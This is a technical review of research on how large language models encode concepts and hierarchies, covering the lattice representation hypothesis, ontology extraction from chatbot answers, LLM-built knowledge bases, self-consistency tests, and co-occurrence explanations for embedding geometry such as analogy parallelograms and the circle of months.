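The method groups objects into concepts but doesn't name them. It also orders the concepts, placing one under another if all of the first concept's objects also belong to the second. "Flying bird" falls under both "bird" and "flying animal", which a tree wouldn't allow. The result is a lattice, an order in which any two concepts have a meet and a join. The meet is the broadest concept that falls under both. To find the meet of "bird" and "flying animal", we combine their attributes and look for objects that have all of them. Only the eagle does, so the meet is "flying bird". The join is the narrowest concept that covers both. To find it,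 we keep only the attributes they share. They share none, so the join is "animal".

The hierarchy depends on which attributes are in the table. The eagle has every attribute that the penguin has, so in this table an eagle is a kind of penguin. Adding a column for "swims" would separate them.

### Attributes as half-spaces

Bo Xiong's *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* proposes that a model's vectors contain such a table implicitly. Park et al. describe a category only by its extension, and Xiong adds the intension. Each attribute m has a direction d and a threshold τ, and an object with vector v has the attribute if

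v · d ≥ τ

The vectors that meet this condition fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where several half-spaces overlap, so a bird of prey lies on the "flies" side of one boundary and the "hunts" side of another. Because real vectors rarely separate cleanly, Xiong also defines a soft version, in which the probability of having the attribute rises smoothly across the boundary.

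Xiong proves that attributes of this kind always produce a concept lattice. But the proof works for any vectors, directions and thresholds, including random ones, because formal concept analysis needs only a table showing which objects have which attributes. Xiong acknowledges in the appendix that this is a standard result once the table is fixed. The theorem is therefore not evidence about language models, and support for the hypothesis has to come from experiments.

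### Recovering attributes and hierarchies

Xiong tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on five parts of WordNet, each with 1,009 to 7,704 objects. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so GPT-4o proposed 60 to 184 for each part, such as "can fly" and "has fur", and marked which objects had each one. An object's vector was the average of the final-layer vectors for all its names, including multi-token names such as "German shepherd". Xiong found each attribute's direction with discriminant analysis, as Park et al. had done for categories, and set the threshold for having the attribute halfway between the average positions of objects with it and objects without it.

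One test checked whether the half-spaces reproduced GPT-4o's table, and another checked whether the resulting attribute profiles could predict which WordNet concepts fall under which others. The results table gives F1 scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found. The baselines used average vectors or random guesses.

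| Domain | Attributes: Xiong's method | Attributes: averages | Attributes: random | Hierarchy: Xiong's method | Hierarchy: averages | Hierarchy: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 63.7 | 45.3 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 47.3 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 63.3 | 47.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| Food | 80.1 | 68.1 | 46.4 | 75.4 | 55.7 | 33.3 |
| Events | 71.5 | 63.9 | 48.6 | 68.3 | 59.1 | 50.2 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 68.4 | 50.1 | 69.6 | 56.8 | 49.8 |

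The highest attribute score was 83.2, for animals and plants in Gemma 7B, and the highest hierarchy score was 77.1, for animals in Llama 3.1 8B. Xiong's method beat the averages in every comparison except the hierarchy of plants in Mistral 7B, where it scored 57.1 against 60.5. Among Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones did slightly better on animals, plants and food, and much better on events and cognition.

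The attribute scores measure agreement with GPT-4o rather than zoological accuracy, so a mistake that GPT-4o and Llama both learned from similar text counts as a success. The hierarchy scores are better evidence in this respect because people built WordNet.

The paper also mentions a training set but doesn't describe how Xiong separated it from the test objects. This matters because, as with Park et al.'s concept vectors, a good fit proves little when the vectors have more entries than there are objects to fit. Llama 3.1 8B's vectors have 4,096 entries, and three of the five domains have fewer than 3,000 objects. If overfitting explained the results, though, the smallest domain should score highest, but events, the smallest, scored lowest. Refitting the directions with the labels shuffled among the objects would show how much of each score comes from the method's flexibility.

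### What the inclusion score measures

To predict the hierarchy, Xiong gives each concept a profile π, which lists its average inner product with every attribute direction, rescaled so that the whole profile has length one. The degree to which A falls under B is then

Inclusion(A in B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m))

where the sums run over all attributes m, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and φ(x) = log(1 + e^x). This is a weighted average of how strongly A has each attribute, with more weight on attributes that are strong in B.

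In the table of three animals, we can write a yes as 1 and a no as 0 and then rescale. The profile of "eagle" becomes (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) and the profile of "bird" becomes (0, 0.71, 0.71). The score for "eagle" in "bird" is 0.64, and the score for "bird" in "eagle" is 0.61. The first score is higher, as it should be, but only by 0.03.

The typical entry in a profile of length one gets smaller as the number of attributes grows. With 100 attributes, it is about 0.1 or −0.1. The weight φ is then 0.74 for an attribute that B has and 0.64 for one that it lacks, so irrelevant attributes count almost as much as relevant ones. The values of σ are also close, about 0.52 and 0.48, and nearly every score is close to 0.5. A threshold can still sort such scores, but they aren't degrees of membership. For entries this small, the score depends mainly on how many attributes A has and how similar the two profiles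 are. Two similar concepts can therefore score well even if neither contains the other.

A test of direction should include reversed pairs, so that a method gets no credit for accepting "an animal is a kind of dog". *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) used such pairs to test probes on Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. The probes were more accurate on the relation from specific to general than on its reverse, and the gap in accuracy was still 0.24 in Llama 3.1.

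A hierarchy must also be transitive. An OWL reasoner guarantees this, but a probe that judges each pair separately does not. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier tests on BERT, an older Google model. One of these, by Lin and Ng, used about 4,000 pairs, some linked directly and some only through intermediate terms. The paper concludes that BERT had only partly learned transitivity.

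### Is a pony a horse and a zebra?

Xiong defines the meet of two concepts as formal concept analysis does, so an object must have all the attributes of both to fall under it. For profiles, however, Xiong swaps the meet and the join by defining the meet as the smaller of the two values for each attribute and the join as the larger.

A concept can be written as a list with 1 for each attribute it requires and 0 for each it doesn't, so that "bird" is (0, 1, 1) and "flying animal" is (1, 0, 0). Their exact meet, (1, 1, 1), requires all three attributes and contains the eagle. Taking the smaller value in each position instead gives their exact join, (0, 0, 0), which requires none of the attributes and contains every animal. Narrower concepts have more attributes, so the smaller values give the wrong meet. They would give the right one if the numbers were degrees of membership, because a thing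 belongs to two categories at once only as much as it belongs to the one it fits less well.

Xiong's examples raise further doubts. The top terms for the join of "dog" and "wolf" include "predator", "animal" and "canine", which cover both. Those for "sparrow" and "robin" include "beak" and "nest", which aren't categories of birds. For the meet of "horse" and "zebra", the list includes "pony", "stallion" and "foal". A pony is a horse but not a zebra, and apart from hybrids, nothing is both. For "eagle" and "falcon", the list includes "hawk" and "osprey", which are neither. These look like words similar to the two inputs, which a search for nearby vectors could also find.

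Xiong also sampled 200 pairs of concepts in each domain and checked how highly the method ranked the correct meet and join. The method did better than random guessing or a search near the average of the two vectors. But WordNet is a weak test of meets, because it is nearly a tree. The animal dataset has 7,473 hypernymy links for 7,342 objects, and a tree of that size would have 7,341. In a tree, two categories share a descendant only if one of them lies above the other. Xiong required every pair to share a descendant, so most pairs were probably like "bird" and "animal", whose meet is "bird", rather than "bird" and "flying animal", whose meet is a third category.

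The attribute scores support the narrower claim that many attributes correspond roughly to half-spaces in these models. There is much weaker evidence that the models combine those attributes in the way a lattice requires.

### The shifting categories of ChatGPT

Researchers can also question the model instead of reading its vectors. In *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, Köhler and Neuhaus (2024) tried to reconstruct the most general categories in ChatGPT 3.5's answers. When they asked directly about its categories, the model gave answers drawn from the philosophical literature, and these didn't match the categories in its other answers. So they asked questions such as "What is the difference between a monkey and a hammer?" The reply contrasted a living organism with an inanimate object, although the question mentioned neither category. They then used the categories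 in follow-up questions, varied the wording, and kept only the categories that came up consistently.

Köhler and Neuhaus published the resulting hierarchy as an OWL file. The top category, "entity", divides mainly into concrete and abstract entities. Concrete entities include objects and occurrences, and objects are either natural or artificial. Much of this is traditional, but some of it is strange. For example, actions are concrete while processes are abstract, so a single skateboard trick is concrete and a ride on the skateboard is abstract. Köhler and Neuhaus found that the hierarchy differs too much from BFO, a widely used ontology that experts built by hand, for any simple translation between the two.

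Outside this stable core, ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent. It classified a shadow as a concrete entity in one conversation and said it wasn't one in another. It sometimes counted litter as an artefact and sometimes didn't. It described national flags as both physical and abstract, then as physical but not abstract in the same session. Setting the model to give the same reply to the same prompt doesn't solve the problem, because a small change of wording can still reverse the answer.

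Some of these contradictions come from ambiguous words. An ontologist would separate a coin from the value it represents, or a hammer as an object from its function. A model trained to predict text can use each word appropriately in context without making these distinctions. Köhler and Neuhaus recommend checking every classification with several prompts before adding it to an ontology.

They also conclude that the model's parameters contain no coherent ontology. They describe the OWL file they reconstructed as a theory of the categories whose existence the generated text implies. That description is sensible, but contradictory answers are weak evidence about what is inside the model. An answer depends on the prompt as well as the parameters, so a stable internal structure could still produce conflicting sentences. People also contradict themselves, as Hampton's participants did about chess.

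### Fifty genres in eight dimensions

In *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method*, Rothenfusser and Blando (2025) asked a language model for coordinates instead of categories. In what they call a vector ontology, each dimension is a meaningful property, each thing is a point, and each category is a region. An ontology of apples might have dimensions for sweetness, juiciness and crispness. Rothenfusser and Blando used eight properties that Spotify assigns to songs, including danceability, energy and tempo, and divided each into six ranges, which gives 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible positions.

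Rothenfusser and Blando then had GPT-4o-mini place 50 musical genres in this space, using 47 phrasings for each genre, from the bare name to "I'm in the mood for jazz music". On average, the 47 answers for a genre fell on only 12.5 different positions. Their average distance from the genre's centre was 0.156, compared with 0.765 for random points.

A model that gave every genre the same position would be perfectly consistent, so random points are an easy baseline to beat. The comparison with Spotify's data for about 15 million songs is more informative. On average, the model's centre for a genre was 0.46 from the genre's centre in the data, compared with 0.66 for randomly paired genres. The model's placements therefore carry some information about the genres, but they are much more consistent than accurate.

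Rothenfusser and Blando named all eight dimensions and their ranges in the prompt, though they describe the experiment as extracting the model's world view. It shows that the model can place genres in a scheme it is given, but not whether it would organise music that way on its own. The result also contains no hypernymy. Bebop might lie close to jazz, but the coordinates would not show that it is a kind of jazz. Rothenfusser and Blando acknowledge that generated answers are an indirect way to study the model's internal vectors.

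### A hundred million statements

In a more open-ended method, the model's answers determine which facts are collected. A researcher gives the model a subject and asks for three-part statements about it, such as (Hammurabi, instanceOf, king). A program then does the same for each new name in the answers, until no new names appear or the budget runs out. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examines the largest such collection, GPTKB v1.5, which contains about 100 million statements from GPT-4.1 and cost over $14,000 to produce.

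In samples that another model checked against web searches, about 75 per cent of the statements were true. As an ontology, the collection has more basic faults. "Person" and "human" are separate classes, with 1,061,852 and 138,840 members. Values for "children" include both names and numbers. The "spouse" relation should hold in both directions, but the collection contains both statements in only 16 per cent of cases. When Ghosh and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing reverse statements, it gave the right one in only 9 per cent of cases. In OWL, all of them could be inferred from one line declaring "spouse" symmetric.

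The taxonomy also fits its contents badly. When the model had to propose general categories, it created separate branches for science, technology, engineering, mathematics, the humanities and the arts. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 60 per cent fell under the humanities and 23.8 per cent under the arts, but only 0.2 per cent under science.

The model produced this hierarchy because the researchers asked for one. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced the method, gives the prompts for setting up a starting taxonomy, scoring how general each class is, and placing it in the tree. A model that follows these prompts will produce a hierarchy whether or not its other answers depend on one.

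Later work has improved the output. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) distinguishes between things that share a name as it builds the collection, which has 66,000 classes. For narrower subjects, *Specific Domain Ontology Construction Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models arranged concepts into mostly coherent hierarchies, but that the results varied between runs minutes apart and none was entirely satisfactory without human help.

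### Do newer models agree with themselves?

ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, so its contradictions might have disappeared in later ones. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In the six ontological tests, each model produced an output, such as an example of a concept or a list of its attributes, and then judged whether that output met the description. The average scores for these tests ranged from 0.60 to 0.91, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

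The newer models were therefore fairly consistent, but not as consistent as an ontology has to be. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the six-yard line of a football pitch as an example with certain attributes, then classified the line as not having all of them. Mistral Large scored −0.44 when judging its own invalid examples, far worse than chance. Mancoridis and Hitzig caution that a general tendency to answer yes could distort such scores.

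Köhler and Neuhaus attribute ChatGPT's opposite answers about shadows to chance. Chance seems to play a smaller part in the newer results. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 tests five times each, on average 92 per cent of a test's runs had the same outcome. Many of the inconsistencies are therefore repeatable, which suggests that they depend on the question and the model.

A model can be consistent and still apply the wrong concept. In a medical comparison, the more consistent models also tended to repeat more of the mistakes that doctors had identified.

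### Model, prompt or corpus?

An ontology that researchers assemble from a model's answers could reflect the model, the prompts or the text the model learned from. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, varied some of these separately. They collected statements about ancient Babylon from GPT-4.1-mini ten times with identical settings, then changed one setting at a time. The table compares the named entities across runs. Exact overlap is the number of names that two runs share, divided by the number that appear in either. A close match is an entity with a nearly identical counterpart in the other run, as measured by a separate model that turns text into vectors.

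| What changed between runs | Exact overlap | Close matches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| The first subject | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| The amount of randomness | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| The model | 0.27 | 49.7% |
| The language of the prompt, with answers translated into English | 0.06 | 28.1% |

Even when nothing changed between them, two runs shared only about a third of their exact names. Classes were somewhat more stable, with an overlap of 0.39 and close matches for 66.9 per cent. Well-known entities recurred more often than obscure ones. The runs seem to share a common core, and keeping only what several runs agree on makes it easier to see. When Giordano and Razniewski compared sets of entities that had each appeared in three runs, close matches rose to 75 per cent.

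Replacing the model made less difference than changing the language. This points to the training corpus as the cause, because different companies train their models on much of the same text, while each language has its own body of writing. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar division in GPT-4.1's statements, where only 22.6 per cent of the paths that led from an English entity to one in another language returned to English. The comparison between models and languages needs some caution, because machine translation lowers the overlap between languages and the figure for different models leaves out three that never finished. Two of those three produced hundreds of thousands of mostly invented entities.

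A more general argument for the corpus is that the people who wrote the training text share a system of categories that governs which words they combine. A model that learns the relations among words well enough to continue any text will therefore pick up much of that system, even if it has no contact with the things the words refer to. As an informal example, ChatGPT can move a story to a different setting by keeping the plot and replacing the characters and objects with ones that belong together in the new setting. This requires some grasp of which things go together.

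On this view, answers should be stable where the corpus contains one agreed scheme and unstable where usage is loose. Consistent with this, *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) found that five models classified species correctly 94.9 per cent of the time. Biologists have written down where each species belongs and many texts repeat it, whereas no comparable authority has settled whether a shadow is a concrete entity.

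The corpus can't explain everything. In GPT-4.1's statements, there are 1.16 women for every man, whereas Wikidata has about five men for every woman. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the difference to deliberate correction of gender bias, which would make it a result of how the developer trained the model. The prompt also determines whether the answers take the form of a tree, a list of statements or eight coordinates.

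Most of the categories in the finished ontology probably come from the corpus. Training determines how the model reproduces them, and the prompts and the researchers' editing give them their explicit form. None of these studies trained the same model on different text, which would be the most direct way to measure what the corpus contributes.

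## How much of the geometry comes from which words occur together?

If most of a model's categories come from its corpus, we should be able to measure some trace of them in the text itself. The simplest thing to measure is which words tend to occur near each other. Since 2025, several papers have argued that these co-occurrence patterns alone account for many of the shapes that researchers find in language models, including the parallelogram of king, queen, man and woman, the circle of months and the nested categories of WordNet.

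### From word pairs to vectors

Slide a window of, say, 16 words along a large text and count how often each pair of words falls inside it. Let P_ij be the share of all such pairs that consist of words i and j, and let P_i be the overall share of word i. If words were scattered at random, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix is a table that records how far each pair departs from this:

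M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

Each entry lies between −2 and 2, and is zero if the two words occur together as often as expected by chance. A pair that occurs together three times as often as expected has an entry of 2 × (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 1. For pairs close to chance, the entry is nearly equal to log(P_ij / P_i P_j), an older measure called pointwise mutual information.

Word2vec adjusts its vectors so that words which often occur together get large inner products. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025) analyses a close approximation of this training. It ends with the vectors whose inner products best match M, given the number of dimensions available, and these vectors come from M's eigenvectors. An eigenvector φ assigns a number to every word in such a way that multiplying by the table only rescales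 the whole pattern:

Mφ = λφ

The scale factor λ is the eigenvalue, and a large one means that the pattern accounts for a lot of the table. With d dimensions, the vector of word i uses the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues:

w_i = (√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), …, √λ_d φ_d(i))

Suppose the table contains only "bird" and "fish", with entries of 1 for each word with itself and 0.5 for the pair. One eigenvector gives both words 0.71 and has an eigenvalue of 1.5. The other gives them 0.71 and −0.71 and has an eigenvalue of 0.5. Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the word vectors (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Their inner product is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, as in the table. With only the first dimension, both words would get 0.87, so the vectors would not distinguish them. Extra dimensions therefore add finer distinctions. During training, the approximate model learns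 these directions one at a time, and on Wikipedia each of the top ones represented a recognisable topic.

In the Wikipedia experiments described below, researchers calculated the word vectors directly from the eigenvectors without running word2vec, so any structure in these vectors must come from the counts.

### Why analogies form parallelograms

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) treats each word as a bundle of attributes with two values each, such as royal or common and male or female. The authors assume that each attribute affects which words occur nearby independently of the other attributes. For example, sharing an attribute might multiply a pair's chance of occurring together by 1.5, and differing in it by 0.5. "King" and "queen" are both royal but differ in gender, so they would occur together 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as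 often as chance predicts.

Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, with one term per attribute. Apart from a constant that is the same for every pair, the table then has just one eigenvector for each attribute. The four words get these coordinates:

| Word | Royal or common | Male or female |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| queen | 0.74 | −0.74 |
| man | −0.74 | 0.74 |
| woman | −0.74 | −0.74 |

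Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives (0.74, −0.74), exactly the vector for "queen". If one attribute had a stronger effect than the other, the square would become a rectangle, but the same arithmetic would still give "queen".

Without the logarithm, the table has additional eigenvectors for combinations of attributes. One of them is positive for "king" and "woman" and negative for "queen" and "man", and including it makes the sum inaccurate. This explains why analogies work better with logarithms, an effect known before the theory. Korchinski and colleagues confirmed the effect on Wikipedia, using a standard set of 19,544 analogies such as "hand is to hands as rat is to rats".

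Direct pairings such as "king" with "queen" matter very little, though they seem to violate the assumption, since writers often mention the two words together precisely because they differ in gender. Earlier researchers had removed all such pairs from a corpus and found that the analogies survived. When Korchinski and colleagues set the corresponding entries in the Wikipedia table to zero, accuracy hardly fell. In a vocabulary of 256 words built from eight attributes, each word has only one partner that differs from it in gender alone, so deleting these pairs changes 256 of 65,536 entries. In the remaining entries, "king" and "man" still have one kind of neighbour and "queen" and "woman" another.

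Real vocabularies also lack words for most combinations of attributes. Analogies still worked very well in a simulation with twelve attributes that included only 15 per cent of the possible words and added noise to the counts.

Parallelograms can also come from sources other than word counts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) derives them from vectors that are sums of parts, with one part for each pairing of a position and what fills it. In models trained on short number sequences, subtracting the vector for 3 1 0 from the vector for 2 1 7 and adding the vector for 3 5 0 should give the vector for 2 5 7. The closest vector was the right one in 99.2 per cent of such tests. A parallelogram is therefore evidence that separate contributions add up, whatever produced them.

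### Circles, timelines and maps

Months don't divide neatly into two-valued attributes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that the co-occurrence entry for two months in Wikipedia text depends almost entirely on the gap between them. For example, January and February have about the same entry as November and December.

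A smaller example with the four seasons shows why this produces a circle. The table's entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. The pattern with 1 for spring, −1 for autumn and 0 for the other two is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 0.8, because multiplying it by the table gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for spring, −0.8 for autumn, and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for summer and winter. The pattern with 1 for summer, −1 for winter and 0 for the other two has the same eigenvalue. With these two patterns as coordinates, spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons go round a circle in order.

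For twelve months, the patterns are cosines and sines. Month number m has the coordinates

√λ_k cos(2πkm/12) and √λ_k sin(2πkm/12)

up to a constant factor, where k is the number of cycles per year. If C(g) is the entry for two months that are g months apart, the eigenvalue is

λ_k = Σ C(g) cos(2πkg/12)

with the sum running over all twelve gaps. Because nearby months occur together most, the wave with one cycle per year has the largest eigenvalue, and it forms the circle. The next wave has two cycles and a smaller eigenvalue. It bends the circle into a saddle, a shape that researchers have nicknamed the Pringle.

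Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Faster waves add ripples to it, which also appear in language models. This wave structure helps explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes could recover dates and coordinates from curved representations, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and the approximation improves as more waves become available. In the Wikipedia vectors, the error of probes for the years 1900 to 2020 shrank at about the predicted rate.

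Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". As predicted, the months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open, rippled curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers assumed that co-occurrence depends only on distance on the map. The predicted patterns vary slowly across the country, for example from one coast to the other, and the patterns in Gemma 2 2B looked similar.

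The comparison with Gemma 2 2B was mostly visual, and for the states the researchers chose the formula's two parameters by eye. Some features of the vectors had nothing to do with time or place. The model splits years into digits, so 1735 and 1835 had similar vectors, and its strongest pattern for the states distinguished names with two tokens, such as New York. In the Wikipedia vectors, the curve of years had kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes, partly because many of the real table's eigenvalues are negative, and no set of vectors can reproduce those exactly with ordinary inner products.

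### Months that never meet

Karkada and colleagues then tested whether the circle depends on months occurring together. Their abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment instead edited a co-occurrence table of 25,000 words. They set every month-month entry to zero, the value expected by chance, and left the rest unchanged. The 1,000-dimensional vectors built from this table still put the months on a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the erased entries.

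The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" does the opposite. Thousands of words vary with the seasons in this way, and together they create a strong yearly pattern that changing 144 entries barely affects. The limited number of dimensions also matters. With enough dimensions, the vectors would reproduce the erased entries as zeros, but 1,000 dimensions can capture only patterns that many words share.

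To check this explanation, the researchers built a table from just the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the month-month entries erased, and the circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months were in no clear order.

Deleting whole sentences would have been a harsher test because it would also have removed some links between months and seasonal words. The experiment is still good evidence that the circle reflects the seasons as a whole and not just lists of months. It is also one of the few experiments in this area that changes the supposed cause, but it does so only for word vectors, and nobody retrained Gemma 2 2B on altered text.

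### How a tree emerges

The same approach works for hypernymy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* begins with a measurement on Wikipedia. The average entry for two nouns falls with the number of steps between them in WordNet, roughly as

f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d)

where d is the number of steps. The table applies this formula to a tree in which "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish".

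| Steps apart | Example | Entry f(d) | Co-occurrence compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bird and animal | 0.57 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | bird and fish | 0.17 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird and plant | 0.05 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird and tree | 0.01 | 1.01 times |

The finest splits are easiest to work out. The split between "bird" and "fish" assigns 1 to "bird", −1 to "fish" and 0 to every other word. Multiplying by the matrix gives "bird" f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80 and "fish" −1.80. Every other word is equally far from both, so it gets zero. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80, and so is the matching one for "flower" and "tree".

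The eigenvector for the split between plants and animals has the value 1 for "plant", −1 for "animal", 0.87 for "flower" and "tree", and −0.87 for "bird" and "fish". "Plant" again gets 1.80 from itself and "animal", plus 2 × 0.87 × (0.572 − 0.048), or about 0.91, from "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". The total, 2.71, is the eigenvalue. The broad split has a larger eigenvalue because more words contribute to it.

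These are the four leading patterns, scaled so that the largest number in each is 1:

| Eigenvalue | Organism | Plant | Animal | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2.71 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The first pattern has the same sign for every word and reflects only how general a word is. The second separates plants from animals, and the last two make the finer splits. Because the two finer splits have equal eigenvalues, any mixture of them is also an eigenvector, so real data may show them blended.

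Nava and Wyart prove that the order doesn't depend on this formula. In any regular tree, if the entries are positive and fall with distance, the main split higher up has an eigenvalue at least as large as the main split lower down. The formula also implies that "bird" and "fish" have slightly similar vectors, with a cosine of about 0.08, while "bird" and "tree" have a cosine below 0.01. This could explain the similarity between sibling categories in Gemma-2B.

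In the organism tree, the Wikipedia vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors both showed the predicted sequence. Nava and Wyart picked this tree as an illustration, so their comparison of many 15-word trees with shuffled versions is more informative. They sampled up to 5,000 trees below each of the 21 starting words that had enough descendants, such as "organism" and "cognition". For every tree, they measured how much the space spanned by the top k eigenvectors overlapped with the predicted one:

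g(k) = (1/k) ‖UᵀV‖²

The columns of U are the k measured eigenvectors, the columns of V are the k predicted ones, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 for identical spaces and averages k/15 for random ones. The Wikipedia vectors and Gemma 2B's vectors both scored well above the shuffled versions. With trees of seven words, 144 starting words qualified, and most of their trees scored higher than a baseline that shuffled words only within each tree.

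In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the match was much weaker, though still better than for shuffled words. Nava and Wyart used single words as prompts and didn't search for the best layer, so their results may underestimate the structure in the middle layers. The theory's strongest support therefore comes only from the fixed vectors of individual tokens.

### Chords and stars

All three explanations rely on symmetry. Shifting every month by one does not change the gaps between months, and swapping "bird" with "fish" does not change any distance in the tree. In the simplest version of the analogy model, switching the gender of every word does not change the table.

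Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, turned this idea into a general theorem. Mathematicians call a set of such rearrangements a group if doing one after another, or undoing one, always gives another member of the set. If g is any rearrangement in the group, the requirement is

M(gx, gy) = M(x, y)

for all words x and y. The theorem states that the group then fixes the possible shapes of the word vectors. Their coordinates come from the group's irreducible representations, its basic building blocks, which for a cycle are the sines and cosines above. The corpus determines only which shapes are largest.

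The researchers tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposing a piece moves all its chords together, and inversion exchanges major and minor chords. A table with these symmetries accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the real co-occurrence table. The theory predicted that the chords would lie on the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how keys are related. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.98. ChordBERT, a small network trained on chord sequences, had the same structure.

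Other researchers had found that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches their positions in the sky. The theory predicts this sphere, and finer waves on its surface called spherical harmonics, if co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two stars. Storan and colleagues found these waves in the predicted order in five of the seven models they examined. In the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2, the average cosine between the positions on the sphere and the real ones was 0.92, compared with 0.12 when they shuffled the stars.

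The link to text is weaker here. A 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia showed no relation between the co-occurrence of star names and the stars' positions, perhaps because these names usually mean something else there. The researchers then screened 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence did track position. Vectors from these books matched the sky with a cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled stars. The vectors were bound to show some of this relation because the researchers had selected the books for it. They attribute the gap between the books and Mistral Large 2 to the amount of text, and a simulation suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text would close it. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the model learned its sphere from such books.

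Storan and colleagues chose months, chords and stars because these clearly have this kind of symmetry. They acknowledge that many families of words lack it.

### Useful structure or a by-product?

Hierarchical geometry has two competing explanations. Park et al. derive it from the requirement that a concept vector change only its own concept, so steering a model from "bird" to "fish" shouldn't change whether it is writing about an animal. On this view, the geometry exists because adjusting concepts separately is useful for prediction. Nava and Wyart argue that the geometry follows from word statistics whether or not the model uses it.

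The statistical explanation predicts more than Park et al.'s theory does. It predicts that the same pattern should appear in vectors calculated from counts of which words occur together, without training a model to write text, and the pattern does appear there. It also predicts that broad splits come before fine ones, which Park et al.'s theory doesn't address. The right angles can't be used to choose between the two explanations, because averaging over nested lists of words tends to produce them anyway.

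The evidence that word statistics cause the geometry in language models is less direct. A model that predicts text well has to reflect which words occur together, so we would expect some match between Gemma 2B and the Wikipedia table under either explanation. Distinguishing them would require training language models on text with altered co-occurrences and checking whether the geometry changes to match. Until someone does this, Nava and Wyart's conclusion that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it" is stronger than their experiments support.

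The two explanations are also more compatible than they seem, because where a structure comes from doesn't determine whether a model uses it. GPT-2 has circles for days and months but can't do calendar sums, while Mistral 7B uses its circle to identify the starting day. Even if both models' circles come from word statistics, only Mistral 7B uses its circle for these sums. Word statistics also reflect facts about the world. For example, "ski" occurs near "December" because people in the northern hemisphere ski in winter and write about it.

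### What word pairs leave out

A table of word pairs contains no word order, so the entry for "bird" and "animal" is the same as the entry for "animal" and "bird". That entry can't show that birds are animals and not the reverse. Some of this information can be recovered from the rest of the table, as the first pattern in the organism tree shows, but only as a general tendency. The table also doesn't record what a sentence asserts. "A whale is not a fish" brings "whale" and "fish" closer together, just as "a trout is a fish" does for "trout" and "fish".

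Ambiguous words are a problem here, as they are for unembedding vectors, because each word has only one row in the table. Nava and Wyart kept only words that they could match to one WordNet meaning, which reduced their vocabulary from 17,566 words to 11,735. Karkada and colleagues left out "May" when they calculated the axes of the circle of months, because the word is usually a verb.

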